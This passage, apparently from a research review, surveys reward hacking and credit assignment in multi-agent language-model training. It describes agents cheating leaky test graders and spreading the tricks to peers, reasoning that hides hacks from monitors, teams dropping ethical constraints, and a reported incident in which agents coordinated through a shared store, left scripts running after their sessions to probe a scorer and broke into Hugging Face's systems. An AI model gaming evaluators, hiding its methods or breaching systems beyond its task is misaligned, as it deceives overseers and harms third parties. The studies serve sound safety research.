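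GRPO could undo some of this protection. Suppose all four attempts at an easy problem are correct and earn 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 after bonuses. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training would favour the better-graded attempts over the other two as strongly as it normally favours correct answers over wrong ones. Li, Tian and colleagues describe SEPO as an empirical method without a theoretical guarantee.

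Two studies give reasons for caution about self-grading. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed a set of files and reported every change as an improvement, so relying on its reports meant accepting every change. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared grades among 12 language-model agents. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, peer grades tracked correctness better than self-grades did. But the grades also depended on the order of the answers and on whether the grader could see who wrote them. A trained agent might learn to exploit these weaknesses.

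### Approval that ignores later rewards

The methods so far reward an action partly for what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that connection to prevent gaming that takes more than one step, training each action only on its own reward. An overseer still bases approval on whether the action looks likely to help later, but doesn't see what it leads to.

In their programming experiment, a model first writes tests for a request and then writes code. Another model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but not coverage. The code's reward depends on how many of those tests it passes. The invented marks below show how the first model could exploit this.

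| Tests written | Mark for tests | Mark for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and demanding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct but all with the same answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, so it favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.9, so the reward does not favour the trivial ones.

The real runs followed this pattern across ten random seeds. Models trained the ordinary way got higher rewards by writing trivial tests, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA got lower rewards but wrote better programs, with the same grades available. The gaming arose when training credited the first step with the reward for the second; grading each step was not enough to cause it.

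In a loan experiment, a model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, then used the tone to make its decision. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the nationality in the applications, which greatly reduced the model's score but had no effect on models trained with MONA.

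A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty does not explain why the model hid the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions instead, and the model still avoided mentioning nationality directly.

In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model finish the job. The trick returned, because a summary with the right tone led the frozen model to the decision that earned the reward. This is directly relevant to counterfactual credit, because C3 also scores a message by letting the rest of the team finish the job. Credit based on real outcomes can therefore teach an early agent to set up a loophole for a later one. The experiment did not measure whether this happens faster or slower than under a shared reward, so it does not test the March 2026 warning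 about speed.

MONA does not prevent gaming that takes only a single step. A coder could still write a program that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. MONA also would not fix a judge like Park's that gives high marks to broken code, since one agent can earn those marks alone. It limits what agents can learn, because they get no credit for a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider the risks too small to justify this limit.

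### Whether detailed credit finds the steps that matter

A score given to one step does not necessarily measure what that step contributed. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the two surveys) tested this with a single agent doing text-based household tasks. News of the work in August 2026 presented it as evidence that common credit signals fail to find the causally important steps, but the revised preprint supports a narrower conclusion.

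Zhang estimated each step's effect by rerunning the task from that point. The effect is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after four alternatives, which is close to C3's definition of credit. To check these estimates, Zhang ran the whole procedure twice on 172 steps, with 16 reruns of every action each time, for a total of 27,520 reruns.

The two sets of estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of 0.33. This could happen if a few steps had large effects but most had effects so close to zero that noise determined their order. Ranks agreed better within individual runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, but 14 of the 43 runs had too many ties to calculate it. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero, and even carefully measured counterfactual credit could not reliably rank most steps.

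Zhang then compared two signals that need less compute with the earlier estimates of each action's effect, which used three reruns per action. One was a 72-billion-parameter judge that marked each step −1, 0 or 1. The other, called implicit credit, measured the probability the model assigned to its own action when given the outcome. The judge's median rank correlation with the estimated effects was 0.11, which was small but unlikely to be due to chance. For implicit credit it was 0.02, with an interval that included zero. When the estimates used 16 reruns, the judge's correlation was 0.78, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 runs and its interval extended down to zero. Noise in the three-rerun estimates may therefore have made the judge look less accurate than it was.

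A practical test on 30 failed runs used each signal to choose a step to change, and used earlier reruns to choose the alternative action. Choosing the step by implicit credit raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. Choosing the step at random, while still using earlier reruns to choose the alternative, did almost as well. The advantage over random choice was 3.3 points for implicit credit (interval −2.1 to 13.3) and 3.5 points for the judge (interval 0 to 9.0). Much of the gain may have come from finding a better action rather than from knowing which step mattered.

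These results cover one model in one environment, and the intervals are wide enough that the signals could still be useful. They do show that detailed credit is not necessarily sharp, because a judge can mark every step, as MAPPA's coach does, while the marks carry little information about which steps changed the result. If agents then learn to game those marks, the cause is more likely to be that they have an extra target to optimise than that credit has become more precise.

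Benchmarks can hide this weakness. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark of failed runs in which the task is to identify the faulty step. For one system, a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately found the labelled error in all 311 runs. For another, it found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs using only the agent's written reasoning. A judge could therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark without working out how one step affected another. If the judge's marks depended on wording, an agent trained on them could learn to change the wording without fixing the mistake.

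## Controlled experiments: how other agents spread or restrain gaming

An agent can learn a loophole without being rewarded for it, by reading the work of a teammate that was. Even if sharper credit taught a loophole to only one agent, the damage would depend on how the others responded to its code and plans. Several experiments from 2026 study those responses. They show how far a loophole can spread once one agent knows it and what slows the spread, but they cannot show whether sharper credit increases gaming, because none of them varied how precisely training assigned credit.

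### Training agents to cheat a leaky test

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether agents copy cheating from each other. The researchers, at Meta and Duke University, first trained agents that cheated on programming tests, then had them work with agents that had received no such training.

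Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were each trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described how programs can cheat automated tests and called such cheating misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, each model went through 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. The models trained alone, with one reward per attempt, so there was no credit to divide between agents.

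The leaky evaluator used in training ran the submitted code and loaded any files that came with it, so a submission could interfere with its own grading. Hu and colleagues tracked three known tricks: stopping the tests before they recorded a failure, returning an object that passed every comparison, and changing the report of the results. They also ran the programs through a strict evaluator, which called each program in isolation and compared its answers with the expected ones, but they never used its results in training.

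A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. No single condition is enough, because a program can contain a trick and still solve the problem, or fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues read a random sample of 400 confirmed hacks and agreed with the label every time. But the rule undercounts gaming. The Qwen models sometimes wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, and these programs passed the strict evaluator because it used the same test cases.

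During training, all four models began to pass the leaky evaluator more often than the strict one, and the known tricks explained most of the difference. In separate runs, Hu and colleagues described the tricks in the models' instructions. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

The models also wrote some reasoning before each program. For the runs whose instructions did not mention cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a judge and labelled the reasoning that preceded confirmed hacks.

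| Model | Acknowledged the trick | Left it out | Presented it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93.3% of 150 examples. A monitor that read only Gemma's reasoning would have missed all of these hacks. That doesn't show deliberate concealment, since the middle label also covers generic text and the training didn't reward concealment.

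The smaller Qwen model cheated even when Hu and colleagues trained it with instructions that condemned the tricks, which is harder to explain as an omission. It could still identify the tricks as cheating in multiple-choice questions, but when they asked about using a trick in its own code, it tended to answer that the trick prevented cheating.

### How readily other agents copied

Two of the trained models supplied example programs for the next experiments. The larger Qwen model mostly changed the report of the results, and Gemma mostly stopped the tests early. Fourteen other models, which Hu and colleagues call clean, each read 3, 5 or 10 of one source model's programs for other problems, with a note that all of them had passed the automated grader. The clean models then wrote their own programs.

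The table gives the share of confirmed hacks among the new programs a model wrote after reading ten examples. Hu and colleagues chose the examples for passing the leaky evaluator, so some may have been honest programs.

| Clean model | Examples from Qwen | Examples from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
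| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Much stronger models learned the trick from small ones. A low rate can mean that a model would not use the trick or that it could not make it work. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability probably doesn't explain its low rate, but it may explain the low rates of some weaker models.

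Qwen's trick probably spread further because it looks more ordinary. Hu and colleagues point out that a file that changes test reports resembles testing tools a team might reuse, whereas a command that stops the program has no obvious connection with the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 also copied Qwen's trick more often after more examples, in 51.5% of programs after three and 84.9% after ten.

When Hu and colleagues left either the documents or the reinforcement learning out of the sources' training, no clean model produced hacks in more than 2.1% of its programs.

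A low hacking rate on the first attempt can be misleading. In another experiment, a model whose first program failed received the error messages and could try again for up to eight rounds. After ten examples from Qwen, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the table because they cover only problems on which the first attempt failed, and they count a hack in any later round. But they suggest that a model may ignore a trick it has seen until its honest attempts fail.

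### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next set up chains of six clean agents. The first agent read programs from a source, and each later agent read passing programs from the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that a model solved in at most half of its honest attempts, hacks persisted in several chains long after the source had gone.

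A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share *x* of one agent's passing programs are hacks, and the next agent reads *k* of those programs, drawn at random. The chance that exactly one is a hack is about *kx*, and the chance of two or more is negligible. If an agent that reads exactly one hack writes one itself with probability θ₁, the next agent writes a hack with probability about *kx*θ₁.

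Usually, though, the agent reads no hacks at all. Let u₀ be the probability that its program passes in that case. The share of hacks among its passing programs is then about *kx*θ₁/u₀, so each step along the chain multiplies the share by

R = *k*θ₁ / u₀

Hacks die out if R is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, an agent that passes 80% of the time without seeing hacks has R = 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63, while one that passes only 30% of the time has R = 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. If hacks start at a 1% share, after three steps their share is about 0.2% for the first agent and 4.6% for the second. Both agents are equally likely to copy a hack, but the second writes fewer honest programs to dilute it.

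Under this formula, sharper credit could also affect copying in two ways. It would lower R if it made agents better at the real task, because u₀ would rise, and raise R if it made them quicker to use a trick they had seen, because θ₁ would rise. The clean agents in these chains did not train, so the experiment provides no evidence about which effect would be larger.

The calculation assumes that clean agents never invent a hack unprompted and that θ₁ and u₀ stay the same along the chain. It holds only while hacks are rare, and a large initial share could still grow when R is below 1.

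In the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with Gemma's trick, later agents placed the trick inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it. These comments became more common and more persuasive further along the chains. On hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R as 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied hack came with a justification, and below 1 when it did not.

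Models copied the sixth agent's version of the trick far more often than Gemma's original. Qwen3-235B used the trick in 87.1% of programs after seeing ten examples from the sixth agent, compared with 15.6% after ten from Gemma. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 83.2% and 14.7%. No one had trained these agents to write persuasive comments. Later agents may have copied persuasive hacks more often, so those hacks were the ones passed on.

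Hu and colleagues also tested the prediction about dilution by adding honest programs to the pool. From estimates of θ₁ and u₀, they calculated that hacks should stop spreading once honest additions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks spread with no additions, persisted when additions made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains at each level, but the change came roughly at the calculated share. In the invented case with R = 1.67, honest additions would need to make up only a sixth of the candidates.

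### Plans, shared memory and the division of work

The two source models also recommended cheating when Hu and colleagues used them as planners, although both had trained only as coders. The Qwen source recommended it in about 72% of its plans, almost always openly. The Gemma source recommended it in 31%, and presented the trick as a legitimate step in about a third of those plans.

The table gives the share of problems on which the coder produced a confirmed hack when Qwen was the planner. In the third column, the coder could make up to 16 attempts, and the planner revised its plan after each failure.

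| Coder | One plan, one attempt | Revised plans, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

With a clean planner, no coder's gaming rate exceeded 1.0%, even with repeated attempts. Llama-3.3-70B is the most surprising case, because it never copied the trick from Qwen's reference programs but often carried it out when a plan called for it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse, so a model's behaviour in one role is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

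An obedient coder would also make tricks that need two agents easier, because it would follow the planner's suggestion without having learned the trick itself.

Shared memory gave weaker results. A source agent and a clean agent each solved the same 12 problems, one after another, and the clean agent could consult both agents' earlier programs and test results. With Qwen as the source, confirmed hacks made up 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, 16.0% of Qwen3-235B's and 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but none of GPT-5.5's.

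A gaming agent can also attract more work without other agents copying it. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks, choose one of four coders for each problem. They told it to get as many problems as possible solved correctly at low cost, and showed it each coder's earlier programs and record on the leaky evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the gaming coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in the same position. This preference remained without the information about size and cost. In a team that shares its programs, the extra work would also expose more agents to the trick.

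Another model then combined programs from one source and three clean coders into a final answer. As in the chains, gaming succeeded most often where honest work was failing. On problems where only Gemma's program passed the leaky evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7's final answer was a hack 42.7% of the time. When a clean coder's program also passed, no model's final answer was a hack more than 0.9% of the time.

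### Teams that neglect a constraint

A team of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, even if none of them has learned to cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. No agent received extra training.

Their 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical constraint. In one, the agents built a system to recommend 50 news articles and maximise views, using data in which false articles tended to attract more readers. In another, they decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The other ten were consulting assignments based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. An AI judge marked the consulting proposals for business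 value and for ethics, using ethical criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

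Single agents refused consulting assignments more often than teams did, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left the ethical constraint out of the instructions, so agents working on financial projections or web searches never considered it. When agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues didn't reply and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a reviewer approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though the reviewer had already written a more balanced algorithm.

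The pattern resembles overoptimisation, with one score rising as another falls, but no one had trained the teams on the business score. The teams were better at the goal in their instructions and worse at a constraint that the instructions did not state explicitly. The effect nearly vanished with Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

If designers did train such a team on the business score alone, counterfactual credit could make matters worse. An agent whose objection led to a less profitable proposal would receive negative credit for that message. A shared reward would instead give the whole team the lower score, without singling out the agent that objected.

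### Reviewing work before it spreads

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in the planner and coder teams, with Qwen as the gaming planner. In the first, the coder had to check whether its own program really solved the problem and rewrite it if it didn't. This reduced hacking for every coder they tested, although most still produced some hacks.

In the second, a separate verifier accepted or rejected each program that had passed the leaky evaluator. The verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more through when told that the program had passed its tests, so the flawed score misled them too. When the planner and coder received the verifier's objections and tried again, every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended in a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero.

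Even the verifiers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues identified the genuine solutions by reading every program that had reached a verifier and passed the strict evaluator.

The propagation factor shows why those rejections matter. If a verifier accepts a share a_H of hacks and a share a_N of other passing programs, then

R with verifier = R × a_H / a_N

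For the earlier team with R = 1.67, a verifier that accepts 30% of hacks and 90% of other programs reduces R to 0.56, so hacks die out. One that accepts half of each leaves R at 1.67 and halves the supply of honest programs. A verifier can therefore stop the spread only if it rejects a larger share of hacks than of honest programs.

The formula also assumes that rejected programs never reach another agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that rejecting a cheat is much less effective when other agents can still see it. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheats may therefore keep spreading if a team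 leaves rejected programs in its shared memory, even with a warning attached.

### Training an opponent to find mistakes

Unlike the verifiers, which did not train, the critic in debate training learns alongside the agent it criticises. It is rewarded for persuading the judge that the agent is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training against an AI judge.

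The task was competition-style mathematics with known answers. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the known answers were used only to measure the results. In the baseline, Alice trained alone against the same judge.

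Because the two rewards add up to 1, Bob gains by exposing any trick Alice uses on the judge. Agents with a shared reward have the opposite incentive, since a planner that told the judge about the coder's misleading comment would lower its own reward.

Kenton and colleagues measured gaming by how well the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

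MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. In the invented example below, Alice gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones both before and after learning to persuade the judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average mark | Over-reward gap | MCC |
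|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| After | 58 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the judge gets 20 answers wrong, but the over-reward gap is zero because the two kinds of error cancel. The MCC is well below 1, so it reflects the errors. Possible cancellation of this kind was one reason Park's small gap under counterfactual credit was hard to interpret.

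In the baseline, the judge's marks kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC declined steadily. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's marks and training on the known answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the accuracy lasting as training continued, because designers without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

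Alice's tricks in the baseline were crude. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and the rate of impersonation reached about 90% within the first 30% of training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run and became more superficial.

Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This slower training could delay gaming on its own, as it could in Park's experiment. Debate's higher peak accuracy suggests that it did more than slow training, but a baseline at the lower learning rate would be a better test. Preliminary debates against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which is some evidence that Bob's learning mattered. The 2.1-point difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than the published statistics imply, because they treat repeated attempts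 at the same problem as independent.

Bob learned to game the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long and won on almost all prompts, whether or not Alice was right. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, although Bob still used capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. Telling Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking every solution.

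Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob, the critic, because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They worry that a word limit strict enough to stop Bob's tricks might also keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words. This weaker judge was most robust when Alice could reply to the critique, less robust with the critique alone, and least robust with no critic. With this judge, however, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. On tasks with no exact answer, the judge might have even more trouble telling sound criticism from persuasive criticism.

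When Kenton and colleagues trained agents on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the earlier argument that agents form habits from errors that recur across requests.

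The other result comes closest to supporting the warning about sharper credit. In a preliminary run without a critic, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This trained Alice toward the judge's preferences more efficiently than marking each solution separately did, and Alice gamed the judge sooner. A more effective training signal from a flawed judge therefore sped up gaming here, but the run does not isolate the effect of credit, because the comparison also changed the question the judge had to answer and there was only one agent.

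The debates used fairly precise credit. The training program picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several alternatives from that point, much as C3 does. Kenton and colleagues used this method in all the multi-turn runs and did not compare it with a coarser one. Their results show that an opponent can restrain gaming under this kind of credit, but not whether the precision helped or hindered.

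## Reports from production training and live systems

Researchers designed the experiments described so far to study gaming or credit. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators also reported gaming that nobody had planned. Two of the three cases below come from evaluations, where the score was not used to train the model, and the third comes from the training of a commercial agent team.

### The Hugging Face incident

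In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident.

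The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The instructions require the agent to use that flaw, and no other method, to retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof of success. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. An honest agent always fails those tasks, so any passing score on them is an evaluator error.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

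*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that let them calculate the flag for any task in the test without breaking into the program.

The agents kept looking because they had wrongly concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read each agent's transcript and reject any flag obtained by another method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to get around this imagined check. They tried to replace the programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading.

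By working together, the agents learned things that no single agent could have. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to leave behind scripts that would report on the scorer after they had stopped. After many failures, one script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent could not benefit from what its script found, and an error in the script could have made the agent fail its own task.

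One agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to that agent.

The scoring does not explain why agents helped each other. Each agent was scored only on its own task, so one that ended its run early to inform the others gained nothing. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

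Sharing also made loopholes easier to find, because every agent that read the board could see what any one agent had discovered. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of copying in their experiments, but on a much smaller scale.

### Why METR thinks the agents were after the scorer

This research led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR used AI to label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when most of them joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

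| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to settle the question. METR bases its conclusion more on a second classification, in which about 60% of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer and about 30% by solutions or records. Many agents were also already confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. But the two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier run might contain a solution, evidence about the scorer or both. OpenAI places more emphasis on the models' attempts to solve the test, and describes the attack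 as a by-product of those attempts.

METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully.

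The transcripts are not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had disguised some of their commands, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR did not closely examine what the agents submitted, and many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything. Its account therefore shows a large effort to game an evaluator but does not give an over-reward gap.

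### What training may have contributed

OpenAI traces the message board back to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note asking others to upload a missing file. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. The research model behind most of the July attack trained while agents were using this earlier board.

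Training could have reinforced the habit. If an agent got a missing file through the board and then completed its task, giving every step the same credit would make all of its steps more likely, including the request for help. Counterfactual credit might reinforce the request even more strongly, because the agent would have failed without the file. Both rules would reward using the board, and the incident provides no way to compare them.

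METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An article in The Decoder on METR's call for independent investigations of such incidents lists questions that a search for root causes would have to answer, including whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. Answering this would not show that the form of credit was responsible. To test that, OpenAI would have to train the same model on the same tasks under two credit rules.

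### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, a few weeks before the incident, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated too often in a test of software skills for its score to mean much. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

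| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The choice of rule also affects how the model ranks against others. The Decoder notes that METR earlier estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol is below that figure under METR's usual rule and far above it under the other two.

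Long tasks can have this much influence because there are so few of them. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or longer. Suppose a model solves two of the five honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate on long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the two cheating attempts, the rate is 67%, but from only three tasks. The 50% point would be below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, and above it under the other two rules.

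Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. If METR detected every case, the model's ability without cheating lies somewhere between the two results, apart from sampling error. Leaving out the cheating attempts could make the model look better than it is, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

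METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's measurement shows that a commercial model can exploit an evaluator so often that its score cannot be interpreted. It does not show which part of training led to the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Because METR tested a single model, there was also no credit to divide between agents.

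An experiment on credit rules could have the same problem if the hidden tests used to measure true performance share a loophole with the evaluator. If sharper credit led the agents to exploit that loophole, both scores would rise, the over-reward gap would stay small, and the agents would appear to have become better at the task.

### Starting subagents for the reward

The third case comes from the training of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's commercial agent team. An orchestrator agent divides a job into subtasks and creates subagents that work on them in parallel. Among the sources in Zhang's survey of agent teams, Kimi K2.5 is the only public industrial system whose developer explicitly describes training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

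The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward as

reward = λ₁ × reward for starting subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + result of the whole task

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two terms count. The Kimi team added the first term because an orchestrator can settle into doing all the work itself. But an orchestrator can earn that term by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The team calls this "spurious parallelism" and describes it as reward hacking. The second term is meant to prevent it by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Both weights fall to zero during training, so by the end only the result of the whole task counts.

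The invented figures below show what each change does. In this example, the first term rises by 0.1 for every subagent, up to 1, and each weight is 0.3 when in use.

| Strategy | Subtasks finished | Task result | Reward with first term only | Reward with both terms | Reward once weights reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | None set | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three useful subtasks | 90% | 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
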